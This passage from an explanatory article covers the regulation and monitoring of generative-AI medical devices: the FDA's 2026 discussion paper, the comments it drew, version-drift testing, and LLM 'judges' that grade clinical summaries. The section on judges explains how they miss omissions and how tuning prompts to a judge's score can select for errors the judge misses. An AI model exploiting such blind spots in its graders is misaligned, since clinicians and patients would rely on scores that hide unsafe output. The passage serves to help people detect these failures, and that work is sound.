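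These studies changed instructions or compared different models, so they don't measure how much clinical answers change between successive versions of one commercial model. A manufacturer can measure that directly, but it has to allow for the variation between runs. Suppose it runs the old version twice on 500 stored records, and the two runs differ on an important point in 30 of them. It then compares the old version with the new one and finds important differences in 75. That is about 45 more than the variation between runs would explain.

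Clinicians who don't know which version wrote which summary then review the 75 pairs. They prefer the new summary in 40 cases and the old one in 35. The net gain is five patients, or 1% of the total, so an average score would show almost no change. But 35 patients got a worse summary, some by chance, and the reviewers need to check whether those patients have something in common.

### The FDA's discussion paper

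The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, sets out options for regulating these devices. It isn't guidance and doesn't change policy. The agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away.

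The FDA would judge risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It would test the finished device rather than the foundation model alone. The results would serve as a baseline, and after an update the manufacturer could repeat the tests to check whether performance had declined.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three sources of change that concern the FDA, which are the manufacturer's own updates, a model that keeps evolving, and updates by the foundation model's developer. The agency is considering controls that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before release. Predetermined plans are one option, but the agency acknowledges that manufacturers may struggle to specify these changes fully in advance. It also asks how a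 manufacturer can detect and respond to a supplier's update, for example through contracts and technical controls.

Under one proposal, the developer of a foundation model could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA about training data, known failures and commitments on updates. Manufacturers could refer to that file in their applications, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Developers may see little reason to take part, and a commitment on updates helps a hospital only if the old version stays available long enough to test the new one.

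For monitoring, the FDA suggests repeating the original tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for declining performance. It also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards.

### Responses to the paper

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. They came from patients, healthcare providers and medical technology companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

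In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two measures of risk but wants objective criteria for applying them, so that similar devices get similar treatment. It objects to testing for general "competency", which the FDA modelled on how doctors qualify, and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs. Task-specific tests would also suit change control better, because a manufacturer can repeat them after each update and see which task got worse.

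Opinion outside the docket also differs on the proposal to accept less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours it, arguing that a study before release captures one version in one population, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It has proposed nightly tests to detect when a supplier changes a model without notice. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to the companies that would benefit, but the nightly tests are still a sensible idea.

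Lenz (2026) is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The existing quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without such a change. Lenz also points out that the FDA has accepted this kind of trade in principle before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Whether the trade is safe depends on how quickly monitoring detects a problem. Suppose the invented hospital summarises all 20,000 admissions a year and clinicians check 50 summaries a week. If the share with an important omission rises from 2% to 4%, they must check about 390 summaries to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That takes nearly eight weeks, during which about 60 more patients get a summary with an important omission than before the rise. A hospital might accept this for a tool that drafts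 routine letters, but would be unlikely to accept it for one that recommends doses.

### Grading by a second model

Clinicians can't read everything these systems write. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. Manufacturers therefore use a second language model, often called a judge, to grade the output against written criteria. Clinicians grade a modest number of cases to calibrate the judge, which then grades thousands.

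Judges are worst at detecting omissions. In a study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs could hardly tell a complete note from the same note with one fact removed, though they were good at detecting added or altered facts. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care, judges asked for a pass or fail passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. High overall agreement with clinicians can hide these failures. If clinicians rate 5 notes in 100 unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with them on 95% of the notes but misses every unsafe one.

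The judge can also change, because it too has a prompt, settings and perhaps a foundation model that belongs to somebody else. When scores fall, the hospital has to find out whether the summaries got worse or the grading got stricter. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend fixing the judge's whole configuration and regularly giving it the same reference cases, which clinicians have already graded. If the hospital also keeps a set of patient records for the summariser to process again, it can narrow down the cause:

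| What the hospital finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The judge gives old, stored summaries different grades from before | The judge has changed |
| Grades for the stored summaries are steady, but fresh summaries of the stored records score lower | The summariser has changed |
| Both are steady, but summaries of this month's patients score lower | The patients or their notes have changed |
| All the judge's scores are steady, but clinicians find more errors in this month's summaries | The judge is missing errors in current cases |

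The hospital needs clinicians to review fresh cases to discover the last problem. Fixed cases show whether the judge still grades last year's notes as it did last year, but not whether it can grade notes that use a new record template or describe a new group of patients. The clinicians should grade without seeing the judge's verdict, and their sample should include summaries that the judge passed.

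Using a judge to choose updates creates a further problem, because the manufacturer may select for errors that the judge misses. For example, if the judge doesn't penalize missing follow-up instructions, a team that tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest score may choose one that omits them more often. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want independent clinicians to compare the new version with the old one on cases that nobody used in development. A second judge from another company can't replace this review, since different judges can miss the same errors.

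### Fixing every layer or limiting the use

Freezing can still work if the manufacturer keeps every layer of the software unchanged. If a company runs its own copy of a model with a saved prompt and a dated set of documents, the wording of the output will vary, but the error rate on a given set of records should stay the same. Reviewers can test that rate, compare versions and return to an earlier one. The obstacles are mainly commercial, because running a large model is expensive and some developers won't supply a copy.

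However, some layers shouldn't stay fixed for long. A system that answers questions about drugs from last year's documents will miss this year's safety warnings, so somebody has to update the documents on a schedule and test the system each time. The patients and their notes will change too. Kopanitsa's four frozen systems all got worse, and a frozen language model is exposed to the same changes around it. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association has nevertheless told the FDA that locked models may not require monitoring after release, MedTech Dive reports.

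The opposite view is that nobody can test an open-ended system thoroughly or stop a supplier from changing it, so control has to come from monitoring and limits on use. Monitoring alone is a poor replacement for testing, given eight-week delays, judges that miss omissions and doctors who check less over time. Limits on use are more promising because they reduce the harm from unnoticed errors. The invented hospital could have ordinary software copy allergies and current medicines directly from the patient's record, so that the language model cannot leave them out. Innolitics describes a similar division in UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025 that combines a conversational language model with a fixed protocol underneath.

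Limits are easier to enforce on a summariser than on a chatbot. The FDA recognises in its paper that a conversation can begin with general information and gradually turn into advice on treatment. A disclaimer at the end doesn't undo that advice.

The two approaches conflict mainly when a supplier can replace the model without notice. The manufacturer should then seek a contract that guarantees a dated version, advance notice of its withdrawal and enough time to test its replacement on the same cases. If the supplier refuses, the hospital should assume that the system could change at any time. It should use the system only where a mistake would do little harm or a clinician can realistically check every output against the original notes.
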